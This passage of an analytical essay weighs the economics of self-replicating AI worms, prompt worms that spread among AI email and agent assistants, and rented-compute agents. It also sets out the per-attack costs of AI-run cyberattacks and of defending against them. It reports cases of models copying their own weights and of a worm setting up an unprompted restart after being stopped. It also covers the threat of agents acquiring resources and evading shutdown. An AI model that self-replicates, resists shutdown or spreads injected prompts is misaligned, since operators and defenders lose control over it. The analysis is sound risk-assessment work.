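This speed depended heavily on the setup. All four machines had a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the researchers had arranged for each copy to find one easy, undefended target. In their more controlled tests of Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% at the first hop to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. With a single try at each hop, the chance of completing all three would be about one in 1,000. If another suitable target is within reach, a worm can keep trying, so a low success rate only slows it down.

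### Television boxes instead of data centers

A worm that could run on cheap household devices would not need to capture expensive GPUs. Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, argue in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be only months away from this. They expect such a worm to double in number every few days and to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point. Their experiments cover some of the necessary steps.

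| Step | Shown or projected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware | Shown | A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on 8 of 9 hardware types |
| Running a larger model on cheap devices | Shown, with researchers doing the setup | A model with 26 billion parameters ran across 15 television boxes |
| Spreading a model through a network of devices | Shown on simulated devices that required no login | The model GLM-5.2 reached all 8 devices in 4 of 5 trials |
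| A small model carrying out the whole cycle | Projected | Possible soon after the end of 2026 if past progress continues |
| Doubling every few days on household devices | Projected | No test on real household networks |

Even in the successful steps, no model copied itself. According to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news article on the experiments, the model with 9 billion parameters installed a different model with 8 billion. GLM-5.2 was too large for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and spread a much smaller model.

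The television boxes cost about $55 each and had 4 gigabytes of memory. Together, 15 of them produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a 100-word paragraph takes five or six minutes.

量子位's article also mentions Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, many of them boxes of this kind. If a worm took over that many boxes, their combined output would equal that of about 40 H100s. Renting 40 H100s costs about $670,000 a year at the price Clark quotes, so each box's computing power is worth about 33 cents a year.

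Whether such a worm could double in days depends on how much it has to work out for each device. Guan and colleagues' worm made hundreds of requests to its model per target. If a target takes 300 requests and each answer is 500 tokens long, a group of 15 boxes needs about four and a half days just to write the answers for one target. To double, the group must seize 15 more boxes, which would take more than two months if each box needed its own plan.

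A worm could work much faster if it reused what it learned on the first box to attack identical ones. In the Anthropic experiments, passing notes about earlier problems to later copies raised the rate of successful installation from 45% to as much as 84%, according to 量子位. Reuse helps the attacker because the worm does some of the work once instead of repeating it for every host. But like an ordinary worm, one that enters every box the same way can be stopped everywhere by a single patch, although the makers of cheap television boxes rarely supply patches.

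Much smaller models fit on a single cheap device but make more mistakes. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) put a one-billion-parameter model on a small home computer and let it control three devices. The model tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist. This was one informal test, but a model that makes such errors would be unlikely to complete hundreds of steps correctly.

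The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) collects outside reactions. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of Rocky Linux, objected that the experiments involved no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that Anthropic had designed the setup to succeed. AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv raised similar objections. Wharton professor Ethan Mollick was more sympathetic and called the work a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

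Kurtzer is largely right about the test with GLM-5.2, which did not copy itself and did not have to get past a login. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that the missing login makes their result an upper bound, and that nobody has yet built a complete replicator of this kind. But his objection doesn't apply to the earlier experiments, in which Guan and colleagues' worm broke into machines through common weaknesses and the Qwen models that Air and colleagues tested copied their own weights. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat less novel than it seems, which is fair about copying. The newer claim is that cheap devices will be enough, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

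### Time as a limit

If a worm runs on seized computers, each additional host may therefore cost the attacker almost nothing. The worm is more likely to run short of suitable hardware than money, or to spread so slowly that defenders have time to respond.

In Guan and colleagues' runs, the worm took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network, whereas WannaCry infected about 230,000 machines within a day. The number of infected hosts grew roughly in a straight line at first and then slowed, instead of accelerating as it does with most worms, probably because all the copies shared the same two GPUs' worth of inference. A worm that captured GPUs as it spread might speed up, but one that began with a single GPU could be slower at the start, as Guan and colleagues note.

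The next table shows how long growth from one host to a million (20 doublings) would take if it never slowed. The times for the first three worms come from measurements of real outbreaks. The last row uses three days to represent Zhou and Freeman's expectation of "days".

| Worm | Doubling time | Time from one host to a million |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 12 hours |
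| WannaCry | 1.2 hours | 1 day |
| AI worm on household devices | 3 days | 2 months |

Slow growth can raise the attacker's average cost per host, because a low c is valuable only when n is large. Suppose the AI worm in the last row cost $100,000 to build and defenders stopped it after 30 days. It would have reached about 1,000 hosts at an average cost of nearly $100 each, even though every host after the first was free. Many owners can also install a patch within two months, although an AI worm may find another way in.

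Defenders benefit from the extra time only if they notice the attack. Guan and colleagues' worm produced regular patterns of activity that monitoring software could learn to recognize, but they warn that an attacker could use the same model to hide those patterns. In two runs, the worm set up a copy to restart after someone stopped it, without being told to.

Time is also a weaker limit than it was for the tested model. Faster hardware and more efficient models reduce h, and models that write fewer faulty programs raise s. If h halved and s doubled, each new host would take about 4 GPU-hours instead of 16.5. Neither change would make GPU hosts more common, but smaller models with the same abilities would let more machines serve as GPU hosts.

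### Prompts that run on the victim's account

Some self-replicating attacks use AI without carrying a model. Many people now have AI assistants that read and send messages for them, and an assistant can mistake text in a message for an instruction. A self-replicating prompt is text that gets an assistant to pass it on to others. Guan and colleagues describe one example, RAGworm, which Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated in 2025 by spreading it among AI email assistants.

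The text is the replicator here, and the assistants are its hosts. The attack runs on the victim's assistant, so whoever pays for the assistant also pays for the attack's inference. The attacker doesn't need to capture a GPU, because the assistant already has access to a model, often in a company's data center. A cheap phone can therefore be as good a host as a server.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested such prompts on three open-source systems for running AI agents. They withheld the systems' names while the developers worked on fixes. The agents run for long periods and save notes. In controlled tests, prompts spread over three hops, including from one system to another, without anyone clicking on anything. The attacker could only place text where an agent might read it, and needed no conventional software flaw.

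Limiting each agent's permissions did not stop the attack, because the agents used only permissions they already had. Zha and Wang therefore designed a defense that controls when an agent may reread text from outside sources and what it may do afterward. It blocked every attack they had demonstrated, but they built it around those attacks, so this is weaker evidence that it would block prompts written to evade it.

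These prompts avoid the shortage of GPU hosts, but they lose an advantage of an AI worm with its own model. Guan and colleagues argue that AI companies' safety controls can't stop a worm that runs an open-weight model on captured machines. Those controls do matter when a prompt relies on a company's assistant, because the company can filter the prompt for all its customers at once. The developers of an agent system can also change how it handles outside text. Both defenses are shared, and their d is small if updates install automatically.

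The victim's account also limits the attack, because an assistant that has used up its monthly allowance can't pass the attack on until the allowance renews or somebody pays for more.

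## AI agents whose computing power must be paid for

An AI agent that rents servers instead of seizing them must pay for every copy of itself for as long as the copy runs. An attacker who buys inference to attack one target after another has similar costs, even without making copies. In both cases c is positive, so the cost ratio has an upper limit.

### When can a population of paying agents grow?

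In 2024, METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced a threat model called rogue replication. Air and colleagues describe it as covering autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such agents can buy computing power, so they can spread without breaking into anything.

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as an AI system's ability to make money, use it to get computing power, install itself on new machines, and change its approach when a plan fails. A system can qualify without being able to steal its own weights, since somebody may already have leaked them. Kinniment and colleagues wanted risk assessors to consider thousands or millions of copies that run for years and spend money on increasing their numbers.

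Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, state when a single agent can support itself:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is the agent's revenue over some period. Its costs over the same period are for inference, outside tools, servers and storage, payment fees, and failed attempts. A population of agents persists only if the agents start new copies faster than people shut copies down.

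An agent that just breaks even can't afford a second copy. Suppose each copy earns y a month, costs w a month to run and k to set up, and lasts L months on average before somebody shuts it down. Its surplus pays for (y − w)/k new copies a month, while a share 1/L of the existing copies disappears. The population grows only if

y > w + k/L

At the price Clark quotes, renting an H100 costs about $1.90 an hour, or $1,390 a month. The table uses this price for w and an invented value of $3,000 for k.

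| Average life of a copy | Monthly income per copy that keeps numbers steady | Population if each copy earns $3,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $4,390 | Halves every 1.5 months |
| 3 months | $2,390 | Doubles every 3.4 months |
| 12 months | $1,640 | Doubles every 1.5 months |
| No shutdowns | $1,390 | Doubles every 1.3 months |

A copy that earns $3,000 makes more than twice its rent, but the population still shrinks if copies last only a month. Even if no copies are shut down, the population takes more than five weeks to double, compared with 1.2 hours for WannaCry. Growth is slower still if the agents' creator takes part of the surplus. Qu and colleagues expect agents that share their surplus this way to appear before fully independent ones, because a share gives the creator a reason to release them.

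### Competition for the same income

There is little evidence about how much such agents could earn. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. An H100 costs about $319 a week, so this agent could not have paid for one. They also mention a model that costs about $1 an hour to run under some conditions. At that price, the blogging agent would have about $32 a week left and would need almost two years to save $3,000 for another copy.

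Freelance work pays better, but in one benchmark, leading agents completed only 2.5% of projects to a professional standard. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the rate is probably higher now.

Better models don't necessarily make a population of agents more profitable, because lawful businesses can use them too. A business with the same model pays about the same for inference and doesn't keep losing its accounts. If competition drives the price of the work down toward w, the business can survive, but the agents can't, because they must also cover k/L. They would then need income that lawful businesses don't compete for, such as the proceeds of crime.

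The copies also compete with one another. If some source of income is worth M a month in total, the population stops growing at about

M / (w + k/L)

copies. With an average life of three months, $1 million a month would support about 420 copies. A million copies would need almost $29 billion a year. The $2.7 million that the big spam network of 2010 earned its owners would, as a year's income, pay for 94 copies. A worm runs out of vulnerable machines, but a population of paying agents may run out of customers or victims much sooner.

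*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) simulates a population with these limits. The software contains no AI model. Each copy rents a server, shares freely licensed videos, and checks its finances every 12 hours. It can renew its lease, pay for a new copy, or send its remaining money to another copy before its own lease runs out. With €10,000 and no income, the population grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. With simulated income, it stayed between 40 and 80 servers for 510 days, while 268 copies started and 190 expired.

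Copies that kept smaller reserves multiplied faster when income was high. More cautious copies did not survive better when income paused, although Dogariu and Pouwelse had expected them to. The simulation used the real software with replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server marketplace. It shows that software can rent servers and copy itself without a person, but not that anyone would pay for the service. An agent with its own AI model would also need much more expensive servers.

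### Identity checks and closed accounts

Server companies can check customers' identities to stop a copy from starting. In the 2023 study, one agent tried to sign up with two web hosts during a phishing test. A security check stopped it at the first, and at the second it got stuck clicking the wrong part of the page. The four agents in the study completed only the easiest of 12 tasks.

By 2025, leading models were good at renting servers. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks in *RepliBench*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, the best model had more than a 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. The models could choose a suitable server and pay in cryptocurrency, but they failed completely at an identity check that required a selfie and a matching identity card. The institute expected better image generators to improve results on this check considerably.

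An agent may also be able to avoid identity checks by paying in cryptocurrency. Anyone with the key to a wallet can spend from it, and Qu and colleagues name services that sell inference for cryptocurrency. But agents that pay this way depend on the companies that will deal with them. If half of all copies rent from one company, that company can remove half the population in a day. An identity check is largely a shared defense, although agents could pay a person to open accounts for them, which would raise k.

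Assessments of the overall risk have quickly become outdated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that GPT-5 could complete software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, with a 50% success rate. It estimates that autonomous replication would require the ability to complete tasks that take weeks. In November 2025, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on GPT-5 in this respect. Neither assessment covers the much stronger models of December 2026.

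Some AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic at first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then made it a checkpoint, and in 2026 dropped it from those thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects whether a model can be released.

### The price of a tailored attack

An attacker who can buy a cheap attack on each target has less need for one that copies itself. On December 1, 2026, the UK institute AISI published results for Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is AISI's hardest test so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, although nobody had planted a way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

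Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Constantin (2026) adds in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run cost about $50, while the network had taken five months to design, build and secure.

A few months earlier, a human expert might have been cheaper than an AI agent. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, a personal blog post, compares the cost of an expert with that of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, an easier AISI network. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, so the post multiplies the cost of a run by three or four, the number of runs needed for one success. It assumes that the expert would work for 14 hours and have no failures.

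| Attacker | Network | Cost per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | The Last Ones | $1,750 to $2,625 (estimate) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | $2,900 to $3,500 (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | $168 |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the expert's time on The Last Ones at about 20 hours, which would raise the human cost to $2,500 to $3,800. There is no comparable human figure for Zero Energy, which is the harder network. If an expert could complete it in 14 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 would be about a tenth of the human cost. At the blog post's hourly rates, $168 pays for 53 to 81 minutes of an expert's time.

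Breaking into a real company could cost more or less than $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated security software was running, but nobody was watching for intruders, and an important set of Windows protections was off. A mistake in the network's setup also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. On the other hand, the network had no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that make many companies easier to attack. Zorz notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could also improve the models' results.

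Defenders can greatly raise the cost of a successful attack by responding to intrusions. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes simulated attacks by the US cybersecurity agency CISA on two organizations. The testers got into both. The water facility quickly cut them off, while the government organization failed to act on its security alerts. If defenders like those at the water facility stopped 19 out of 20 attacks, the cost per success would rise from $168 to $3,360.

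Well-tested software is another obstacle. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in real software, some of it widely used. But the model did not solve most of the medium and hard challenges, or any in the top category.

Safeguards may keep many attackers from buying these runs from OpenAI, but they offer little protection once an open-weight model is equally capable. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyberattacks. If that gap holds, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027, and it could run cheaply. A 100-million-token attempt on The Last Ones cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight. However, the two open-weight prices are for failed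 attempts that got much less far than the attacks in the table.

### What defenders pay for the same models

A company with access to GPT-6.2 Astra can run the same kind of attack on itself, presumably also for about $168. Testing once a month would cost about $2,000 a year. The company can give the model passwords and network plans that an attacker lacks, which should make the search cheaper. But it also has to fix what the model finds, and it may need to test again after every major change.

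Suppose the repairs cost $10,000 a year, an invented figure. Then d is about $12,000 and c is $168. If every company spends this much and the attacker tries each company once, the cost ratio approaches about 72. But the same $12,000 also protects against other attackers, and if all attackers together make 72 attempts on each company, the two sides spend about the same.

A company with data worth stealing can still be a profitable target despite the limit of 72. If a successful attack would bring in $10,000 after the cost of collecting the money, attacking is profitable as long as the chance of success is above 1.7%. At the human expert's lowest price, $1,750, the chance of success would have to be above 17.5%. Cheap automation therefore makes tailored attacks on many smaller companies profitable, even though c is well above zero.

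### How much does replication add?

Replication can save an attacker at most the $168. The table compares an attacker who buys inference with a worm that runs on seized computers at no cost to its author. It assumes both succeed equally often, and the gain is averaged over all attempts, including failures.

| Average gain per target | Profit with bought inference | Profit with a free worm |
|---|---|---|
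| $1 | −$167 | $1 |
| $100 | −$68 | $100 |
| $500 | $332 | $500 |
| $10,000 | $9,832 | $10,000 |

Replication raises profit by less than 2% when each target brings in $10,000, but only the worm makes economic sense when each brings in $1, about what WannaCry earned per infected machine. The worm's cost advantage is therefore greatest against home computers and cheap devices, which are also the machines least able to run its model.

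The comparison treats a whole network as one target, which makes bought inference look more expensive than it can be. If Zero Energy had about 20 machines, as The Last Ones does, $168 would come to about $8 per machine. The AI worm that Guan and colleagues tested used up to $31 of GPU time per new host. The two tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but bought inference may already cost less per machine than the market value of the computing a worm uses.

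Buying computing power can also be faster. If the supplier allowed it, an attacker with $168,000 could start 1,000 attacks like the one on Zero Energy at the same time and expect half of them to finish within about 15 hours. Guan and colleagues' worm needed about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network. The buyer can also choose the targets, stop at any time, and avoid leaving copies of the model on victims' machines for investigators to find.

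But an attacker who pays for computing power depends on the company that supplies it. An AI company that notices 1,000 similar attacks can close the accounts behind them, and a company that rents out GPUs can close the account of an attacker who runs an open-weight model on them. A worm avoids this risk because it runs on seized machines. It can also spread on removable drives, as Stuxnet did, to computers with no internet connection, which an agent on a distant server can't reach.

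These advantages do not depend on the price of inference, but the money saved does. If the cost of a tailored attack fell from $168 to $1, replication would save at most $1 per target. Attackers would then have reason to build a worm mainly to escape their suppliers' control or to reach machines they could not attack from outside.
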